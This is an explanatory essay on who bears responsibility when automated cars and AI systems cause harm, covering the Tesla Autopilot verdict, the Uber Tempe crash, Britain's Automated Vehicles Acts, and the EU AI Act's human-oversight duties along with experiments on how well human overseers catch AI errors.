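In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She ruled that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was still pending in July, when several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

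The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, argues that Florida law judges a product by the standards of the year it was made. It says that in 2019 none of the three safeguards was customary and no car on the market would have prevented this crash. It also argues that nobody needs a warning against speeding through a stop sign while searching for a phone. It adds that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering any driver assistance, since the plaintiffs would not demand the same safeguards in a car without it. If so, a manufacturer's safest legal course is to leave such features out.

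The lawyer for Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, Adam Boumel, told Insurance Journal that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla released it before it was safe. There are also good replies to the Chamber in the law it cites. Under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Inattention was foreseeable by 2019. After a Tesla driver died on Autopilot in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB cited overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause and asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The plaintiffs' warning claim is also narrower than the Chamber suggests. People know that distracted driving is dangerous, but it is much less obvious when a system called Autopilot will fail to stop for a parked car.

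The plaintiffs have a harder time answering the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator. Doing so overrode the system and took back part of the driving, so Tesla can argue that he would have crashed in any car. The jury evidently accepted that he would have behaved differently without Autopilot, or that better safeguards would have stopped him, and appeals courts are usually reluctant to reconsider such findings.

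The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts normally follow such rulings on state law.

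The two sides also disagree about how much the jury could award in punitive damages, if it could award any. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom compared the $200 million with the whole loss of $129 million, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The Chamber compares it with Tesla's $42.57 million share, a ratio of 4.7 to 1, and cites a Florida Supreme Court ruling that used the reduced figure. Under that method Tesla could owe at most $127.71 million in punitive damages, for a total of $170.28 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to reduce the punitive damages to three times compensatory damages if it won't throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the Constitution allows no more than a 1 to 1 ratio in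 this case, which would make the total $85.14 million. Without any punitive damages Tesla would pay $42.57 million, less than the plaintiffs had offered to accept.

### Convicting one person or dividing the cost

The criminal case in Tempe could not divide fault between the driver and the company, as the jury did in the Key Largo case. A criminal court decides only whether the defendant in front of it is guilty, and once Polk had cleared Uber, the only defendant left was Vasquez. California prosecutors also charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people in December 2019. Billeaud describes that as probably the first felony case against somebody using a partly automated driving system. Britain, by contrast, has since passed a statute that protects the person in a self-driving car from prosecution for the way it drives.

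A civil jury can find both that a driver behaved recklessly and that the manufacturer should have made his recklessness less likely or less dangerous. This suits supervised automation, because the two failures depend on each other. But percentages such as 67 and 33 are rough judgements, and the jury gave no formula that later juries could apply.

Liability also depends on the supervisor's relationship to the company. Vasquez was Uber's employee, so Uber would ordinarily have been vicariously liable for her carelessness as well as liable for its own. Herzberg's family could have sought full compensation from Uber however fault was divided between the two. McGee was only Tesla's customer, so Tesla isn't liable for his share of the fault. A company that shifts supervision from its employees to its customers may therefore also shift much of the cost of supervisors' mistakes.

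In both cases, finding out what went wrong mattered, along with money and blame. The NTSB gave the fullest explanation of Herzberg's death, but it punished nobody, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Uber paid her family in a settlement, so no court had to decide what the company had done wrong.

### Why attention fades, and what design can do about it

Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. For most of that time, watching the road would not have changed what the car did, and people find it very hard to stay attentive when their attention almost never matters. The NTSB cites examples of people supervising automation badly from studies of air traffic control and industrial monitoring, aircraft crashes, and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can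 make its supervisor more likely to miss a failure when one occurs.

When a failure occurs, an inattentive supervisor has to look up, recognise the danger, decide what to do and move. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. At 44 mph the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so it could not have stopped in time even if she had braked as soon as she looked up. It had travelled roughly 100 metres in the five seconds she was looking down.

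Telling people to concentrate does little about this. Uber already required operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot above the brake. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Those measures help keep drivers' eyes on the road, but a driver can look at the road without noticing much.

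Other changes made the car depend less on the operator. Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second hold and changed its software to keep a record of an object's movements after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber also limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which gave both the software and the operators more time to react.

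The three safeguards in the case against Tesla follow the same reasoning: limit where the system works, check that the driver is watching, and brake if nobody reacts. But the Chamber warns that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold, but its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph at the time, while McGee's was going about 62.

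## Britain's law on self-driving cars: a responsible company named in advance

In Tempe and Key Largo, prosecutors and jurors had to work out who was responsible after somebody died. Britain has tried to settle much of that question in advance. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes a self-driving car's insurer compensate people the car injures, then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The main parts of the 2024 Act are not yet in force, so nobody knows how well they will work.

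The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, designed most of the scheme. They consulted on it three times between 2018 and 2020 and made 75 recommendations in 2022, according to the government's explanatory notes to the 2024 Act.

### Which cars count as self-driving

To be authorised, a car must pass a "self-driving test", which requires that it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. A Tesla on Autopilot like McGee's would fail because its driver has to watch, and that driver remains responsible throughout.

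The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in city streets. To pass, it must drive at least as safely as a "careful and competent" human. That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average driver may be tired or distracted, as the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*. In June 2026 the government published ten draft safety principles, which include anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and taking care around vulnerable road users (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

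The principles describe behaviour and set no numerical targets, such as a maximum crash rate. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the technology trade association techUK supports that choice but wants more guidance. Without a number, a company and the transport secretary could easily disagree about whether a fleet is still safe enough after a few bad crashes.

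The government also wants to stop drivers from mistaking a car they must supervise for one that drives itself. From January 7, 2027, companies may market a vehicle as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" only if the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" isn't among the eight protected terms in the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), but a separate offence in the 2024 Act covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. Either offence carries a sentence of up to two years in prison.

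### The company, the user and the operator

The 2024 Act calls the responsible company the authorised self-driving entity. It will probably be the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to meet its obligations, and its name goes on a public register. It must also make sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. This duty addresses Hilbert's complaint that product law focuses mainly on the moment of sale.

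The company answers to the transport secretary for any "traffic infraction", meaning anything the car does that would be an offence if a person were driving. The law assumes that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so only offences that don't depend on it count. The transport secretary can act against the company without showing that anyone there was careless or could have predicted what the car did. This avoids the problem Matthias raised, at least for regulatory penalties.

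Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them about safety, so lying to them or withholding safety information is a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of crash and such a crash then kills or seriously injures someone. The company may have to nominate a person responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Any senior manager who knowingly went along with the offence is guilty too.

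A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, including dangerous driving. She must still be awake, fit to drive and able to take over, and she can't use a mobile phone. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance, roadworthiness and children's seatbelts. Her immunity doesn't apply if:

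- the car has asked her to take over and the time it gave her has run out;
- the offence concerns where the car has stopped or parked, and she chose to leave it there;
- the car has entered a toll road or charging zone and nobody has paid;
- she has tampered with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it isn't authorised to, or knows that somebody else has.

She commits a separate offence if she lets the car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

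Vehicles with nobody on board who can take over, such as driverless taxis, also need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during a journey. The explanatory notes compare this role to running a bus company. The self-driving entity is still responsible for the driving, but its responsibilities can be hard to separate from the operator's. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of a lorry that leaves its depot with mud over a sensor and fails to detect another vehicle. Perhaps the operator should have cleaned the sensor, and perhaps the software should not have let the lorry drive. Under the 2024 Act, the transport secretary can't penalise the self-driving entity for an infraction that was wholly the operator's fault, which leaves room for argument when both contributed.

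### Handing control back

A car may reach roadworks or bad weather that it can't handle. It then issues a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set time. The 2024 Act tells the transport secretary to make rules so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the handover works as follows:

1. The car makes the demand in a way that any legal user can perceive, including a user with a disability.
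2. It goes on driving safely and legally for long enough for the user to get ready and take over.
3. It alerts the user again when the time runs out.
4. If the user still hasn't taken over, it deals safely with the situation by itself.

This is much fairer to the person in the seat than the arrangement in Tempe, where the alert came too late to help. It also allows for how badly people supervise automation, because the car has to cope even if nobody responds. If the user takes over, she remains immune for a crash caused by something the car did earlier, as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

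The government hasn't decided how long the user should get to take over driving. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* describes one proposal, a minimum interval between the car's demand that the user take over and the handover itself. A longer interval gives the user more time to understand what is happening on the road, but it also requires the car to detect earlier that it is reaching the limits of what it can handle.

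### The insurer pays first

Under the 2018 Act, the insurer is liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The person in the driving seat can claim as well. If a public body's vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, its owner pays instead.

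The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly caused by that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself. A policy may also exclude claims by insured people who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay victims who aren't insured under the policy, though it may then be able to recover the money from the insured person.

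After settling the claim, the insurer can recover from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer whose product was defective or a garage that did a careless repair. Naming a company as the self-driving entity doesn't by itself make it liable to victims, so the insurer still has to prove negligence or a defect under ordinary law, which is hard when the software is opaque. But an insurer can do this more easily than an injured pedestrian, because it has more money and expertise and can compare many crashes. If it fails, it bears the cost even if the software was at fault, and will probably pass it on to motorists through higher premiums.

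The 2024 Act also lets the transport secretary issue a "redress notice" if an infraction causes loss to road users. The notice orders the self-driving entity to remedy the loss or compensate the road users, who can collect the money as a debt.

### Stopping a car, and finding out why it crashed

The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single infraction, a breach of its conditions, or a finding that the car no longer passes the self-driving test. The transport secretary can also suspend it temporarily while investigating a suspicion of any of these. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but in an urgent case it responds after the suspension takes effect. It can appeal to a tribunal. Because one authorisation can cover every car of a type, a suspension can take a faulty system off the roads before it hurts anyone else. A user who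 couldn't reasonably have known about the suspension keeps her immunity.

The transport secretary can also impose fines or order the company to prevent similar infractions. Separate inspectors will investigate what caused a crash, to reduce the risk of another. They can demand data, search premises (usually with a warrant) and interview witnesses before the police do, although regulations may limit their powers over the police. Like the NTSB, they don't decide blame or liability, but they may report facts from which other people can infer either. Their recommendations aren't binding.

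Keeping the two jobs apart should make people more willing to talk to the inspectors. How much more willing may depend on whether courts can use the inspectors' reports and the information behind them. The 2024 Act leaves that question to later regulations.

### One crash, step by step

Suppose an authorised car is driving itself on a motorway with a user-in-charge in the driving seat. It changes lanes into a motorcyclist and badly injures him. His losses come to £100,000, but he was speeding, and a court would hold him 20% responsible.

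The car's insurer pays him £80,000. If the insurer can prove that defective software caused the lane change, it recovers the money from the manufacturer. The user can't be convicted of careless driving. The transport secretary looks into whether the lane change was an infraction, and if it was, can fine the company, order it to fix the software and suspend every car of that type. An inspector may investigate the cause separately. The police can check whether the user had tampered with the car, and prosecutors can charge the company if it concealed test results that showed the danger.

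If the car had asked the user to take over before some roadworks and she had ignored the request, her legal position would depend on when and why the crash happened.

| The crash happens | Can prosecutors charge her over the driving? | Does the company face penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Before her time to take over runs out | No | Yes, if the car committed an infraction |
| Afterwards, because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response | No | Yes |
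| Afterwards, although the car responded as its authorisation required | Yes | Probably not |
| After she takes over late and drives carelessly | Yes | Probably not |

The difficult cases fall between the second and third rows. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be doing the safest thing it can and still cause a crash. If the user points to enough evidence that the car failed to deal safely with the situation, the prosecution has to disprove this failure beyond reasonable doubt. But the user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, so she needs the car's data.

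The motorcyclist's position changes much less. If the car caused the crash while it was still driving itself, the insurer pays him even if the user ignored the demand. If she had already taken over, he has to show that she was careless, as he would after any other crash, and her motor insurance covers the claim. If she is hurt too, ignoring the demand may reduce her compensation.

If the motorcyclist dies and the company has been honest with the regulator, quite possibly nobody will be convicted. His family would get money and an explanation. They might still feel Danaher's retribution gap, because a human driver who made the same lane change could have gone to prison.

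### What is in force, and what remains open

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The insurer-pays-first rule, for cars on a government list that authorisation will later replace |
| January 1, 2026 | Wider offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts, which now cover software |
| May 15, 2026 | Permits for self-driving taxi and bus services |
| January 7, 2027 | Restrictions on marketing terms |

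Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* is the source for the January 2026 changes, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) is the source for the later dates. In May 2026, the government also invited operators to join a pilot of passenger services and expected the first passengers by the end of the year.

The central part of the scheme has yet to start, because the transport secretary can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles. Without an authorised car, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity. The consultation on the principles closed in September 2026, and techUK expects another on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. According to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*, the government is aiming for full implementation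 in 2027, which looks tight.

The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the wider framework between December 2025 and March 2026. Besides the handover interval, it asked how to license operators, enforce the rules and investigate crashes, and who should have access to the data stored in the car, as Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* (2025) explains. Insurers care a great deal about this access because they need to know whether the software or a person was driving, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The 2024 Act lets the government require companies to share data with insurers, but regulations will have to set the details. It is also unsettled whether the safety principles will help to judge individual crashes and penalties, though Clinch and Chamberlayne report that officials acknowledge they might.

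### Why other uses of AI are harder to cover

The British government can name a responsible company in advance because it already controls who may use the roads. Cars have registration plates, and police officers will be able to seize a car that appears to be driving itself illegally. Most AI systems need no comparable permission. For example, anyone can offer a chatbot built on a freely available model.

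Driving is also a fairly well-defined activity. Traffic law already describes most of what a driver must not do, so the 2024 Act could use those rules to determine when a self-driving car has driven improperly. The transport secretary can confine a car to the roads and conditions it can handle. A general-purpose AI agent, by contrast, may do tasks as different as writing code and negotiating a purchase. No existing body of rules covers all of them, and it would be hard to define "careful and competent" conduct for such an agent.

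Finally, the 2018 Act extended insurance that British motorists already had to carry, and insurers have long experience of what crashes cost. A government that wanted compulsory insurance for AI in general would first have to help create much of the market. The Act's rule covers death, injury and damage to property, so PocketOS might have received nothing for its outage under a similar rule for AI agents.

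The British approach would probably transfer best to areas such as medical devices, where regulators already approve products for particular uses and their users often carry insurance. It offers much less to people injured by a supervised car, because its driver is still legally responsible for watching the road.

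## Europe's duty of human oversight and the experiments that test it

The European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of supervision that failed in Tempe. For "high-risk" AI systems, the provider must make human oversight possible and the deployer must assign people to do it. These duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Experiments have given good reason to doubt that a person assigned to watch an AI system will catch its mistakes.

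A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that European safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because people use it in a sensitive area, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk.

### What an overseer must be able to do

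The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the main rule, Article 14 of the AI Act. The rule requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

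The amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. These measures must enable the overseer to do five things. The examples below use a hypothetical overseer of software that ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | For example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems | She knows that the provider tested it mainly on recent graduates, and notices when it starts rejecting nearly everyone over 50 |
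| Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | She remembers that a high score may tempt her to skip the CV |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews someone whom it ranked last |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state | She halts it before the rejection letters go out |

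The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so some high-risk systems won't need all of them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the list mixes concrete demands, such as the stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits. The list also mentions the system's output but not its input. In the Lipps case, the problem was apparently the input, a picture on a fake identity card.

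Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for instance by their faces). A deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

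The rule might not have helped Lipps. It does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where European or national law considers it disproportionate. A second person also helps only if she checks the match herself. Two police forces handled Lipps' match, and one wrongly assumed that the other had checked it further. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in a hiring example, where two designated overseers could each leave the oversight to the other.

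### What the deployer must do

A provider can supply an override button, but it can't make an employer let anyone press it. Article 26 therefore puts separate duties on the deployer. As the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also:

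- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed;
- report any serious incident immediately;
- keep the logs that the system generates, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- tell workers before using the system at their workplace, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

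Police forces have further duties when they run facial recognition on existing images. To search for a particular suspect, they generally need permission within 48 hours at the latest from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. The initial identification of a suspect is exempt if it rests on objective facts directly linked to the crime, so a search like the one in the Lipps case might not need permission. But police may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that harms a person's legal position. In Fargo, this rule would have required police to have other evidence before making an arrest.

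Neither article mentions compensation. They try to prevent harm, and a victim has to look elsewhere in the law for money.

### The postponement

Both articles were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

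The regulation gives two main reasons. The technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

Some systems will be exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply only after a significant change to its design. The provider can also keep selling new units of the same model. A private employer could therefore spend years using an unchanged hiring system that was put on the market in November 2027, without owing applicants the oversight that Article 26 describes. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers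 must comply by August 2, 2030.

### What makes oversight effective

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define "effective". Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | What helps | What gets in the way | Where the AI Act covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or its effects | Working controls, training | Too little time to act | Overriding and stopping; the authority the deployer must give her |
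| Epistemic access | She knows enough to see the risk and choose a response | Clear outputs, expertise, forming her own view first | Exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure | Understanding, monitoring and interpreting |
| Self-control | She can pay attention, decide and follow through | A well-designed job, motivation | Exhaustion, a job too dull to concentrate on | Partly, through awareness of automation bias |
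| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Motivation, training | Conflicting duties, prejudice | Hardly at all |

An overseer has no causal power if her stop button doesn't work or her organisation ignores her objections. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options "pseudo-options". An overseer can also lack the right intentions without being malicious. For example, a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct the software's unfairness may see the two tasks as competing, and neglect the one that her employer doesn't reward.

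On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. So an overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control can't prevent the harm or fairly be blamed for it. If a company blames her anyway, she is a moral crumple zone. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say how much of it a given use requires.

Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into something closer to a working plan. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It breaks oversight down into five questions:

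1. Does the overseer have access to the relevant information in time?
2. Will she notice it?
3. Will she interpret it correctly?
4. Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
5. Is there an intervention that would work, at an acceptable cost?

The framework also spreads oversight across several people. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient. A safety officer looks at results over weeks and may notice that the system has started to miss more cases, which would lead its developers to retrain it. A compliance officer can insist on retraining if patients' reports reveal a problem. This division matters because some faults are invisible in a single case. For example, an overseer can learn almost nothing about whether hiring software discriminates from one woman's rejection, but might find out by reviewing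 a thousand decisions.

Gaube and colleagues concede that people may not be able to supervise systems of interacting AI agents in real time. Before anyone uses such a system, its developers would then have to restrict what the agents can do, much as PocketOS could have limited its access token.

### Automation bias

The AI Act names automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first cognitive bias that EU law has explicitly mentioned. The Act mentions no other cognitive bias, although overseers have others. For example, a judge who sees a "high risk" score before reading a defendant's file may give more weight to the facts that fit the score.

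Knowing about automation bias doesn't increase the attention an overseer can give. As in Tempe, attention fades when a system nearly always works, and Sterz and colleagues point out that it is then rational for people to turn to something else.

The Act also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, even though the bias occurs at the deployer's premises and its causes include motivation and the way an organisation arranges the work. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a bank from giving one employee hundreds of loan applications a day.

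Doctors with more expertise are better able to recognise a machine's wrong diagnosis, but using the machine may erode that expertise over time. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre observational study of colonoscopy on the risk that doctors lose skill after exposure to AI. An observational study can't rule out other causes as firmly as a randomised trial could. If the effect is real, doctors overseeing an AI system could pass every test when the hospital introduces it, but be much less able to catch its errors a few years later.

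### Fair and discriminatory advice on hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, ran the most direct test of Article 14's purpose. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) examines whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a smaller extent, Germans.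 The "fair" models left both characteristics out.

That summer, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. The researchers told them which kind of model they had and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. They also paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

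| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Little or no bias | Bias not reduced |
| Discriminatory AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice.

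Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. This does not rule out automation bias, because the discriminatory model still changed whom the professionals chose, reversing their preference for women. They ignored much of the advice, but this did not make them better at ignoring the bad advice, so an overseer who often disagrees with a system may not be correcting its errors.

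The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent with either model or with none, so even a fair AI did not remove human bias, and removing the AI would not have made decisions neutral. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

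The stakes were low, since participants earned only a few euros, and adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job. In a real bank, an overseer might worry more about discriminating, or about contradicting software that her manager had bought. But the experiment made oversight easier than it often is, because the researchers told participants that the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research service, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

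### A drone with six choices, or one

If overseers make poor choices, a designer could remove the bad options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy and people's sense of responsibility.

In one experiment, 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and the overseer had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the overseer's group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It never greyed out the correct action, but the tenth video had no correct action, so everyone experienced a crash before answering questions about responsibility.

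People with only one available action saved the drone more often than any other group and decided faster. Cutting the choices from six to four or two did not significantly change accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

The group with one action also felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They thought they had contributed less to it and had understood the situation less well, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six.

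The people with one button were largely right by the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. They could press it or do nothing, and in the last video both led to a crash. The machine performed best here when the human contributed least, which raises the question of why a human was there. If the purpose was to have someone to hold responsible, this design fails to achieve it.

Leaving the overseer two buttons doesn't solve the problem either, because a company could offer one sensible option and one useless one, so that the overseer feels responsible for a decision the system has really made. Faas and colleagues warn against this and argue that it should not satisfy the AI Act. However, their experiment measured only how responsible people felt. The participants probably had little experience of flying drones and faced no real consequences. A trained operator who could lose her licence might feel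 responsible even with one button. A real AI would also sometimes grey out the right action, which the simulated one never did.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In a broader criticism, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws, that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI. Washington State allows certain uses of facial recognition if important decisions get "meaningful human review".

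Green finds two flaws in such policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, lawmakers who believe that oversight works will allow algorithms they would otherwise have rejected as inaccurate or unfair, even though overseers can't reliably correct these problems. When such an algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision.

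This would make an accountability gap worse while appearing to close it. Someone is formally responsible for every decision, but that person may be a junior official with little time, and the people who chose the system may not be held accountable at all.

Green does not want governments to ban all algorithms or to let them run unsupervised. The proposal is to move the burden to the institution, in two stages:

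1. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency explains in writing why it is suitable. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it has to produce evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
2. The agency publishes its explanation, and can't use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

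An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy would fail this procedure, no matter how many people the agency assigned to watch it. As with Britain's approach to self-driving cars, someone has to justify the system before it reaches the public. In Fargo, that requirement would have forced the police leadership to find out about the software.

The Joint Research Centre's results are fairly strong evidence for the first flaw Green describes, at least for discrimination. They also show a problem with Green's remedy, because the professionals who decided without AI were biased too. An agency that rejects an algorithm may go back to decisions that are no fairer and that nobody has tested. Green's second stage also depends on the quality of the review, since members of the public could approve a popular but unfair system. The procedure covers government agencies, not private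 employers or banks.

Sterz and colleagues think the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests, because operators did catch a system's errors in some studies. They also describe a method in which a model proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The system decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. People who choose from such a set are more accurate on certain tasks. But reducing the options to two didn't help in the drone experiment, so the method's value seems to depend on the task.

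### Giving overseers a better chance

Much of the reply to Green is that organisations have asked people to oversee AI under conditions where almost anyone would fail. Several changes could improve those conditions.

Training can include examples of the system's mistakes, since overseers who practise with wrong outputs may become better at recognising them than those who only hear a lecture on automation bias. Designers can also have overseers enter their own judgement before the interface shows the AI's answer. This seems to reduce the influence of the AI's suggestion, though people like such systems less and save less time with them. Explaining the AI's outputs is a less certain remedy. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could see why an applicant had received a grade but still failed to separate good advice from bad.

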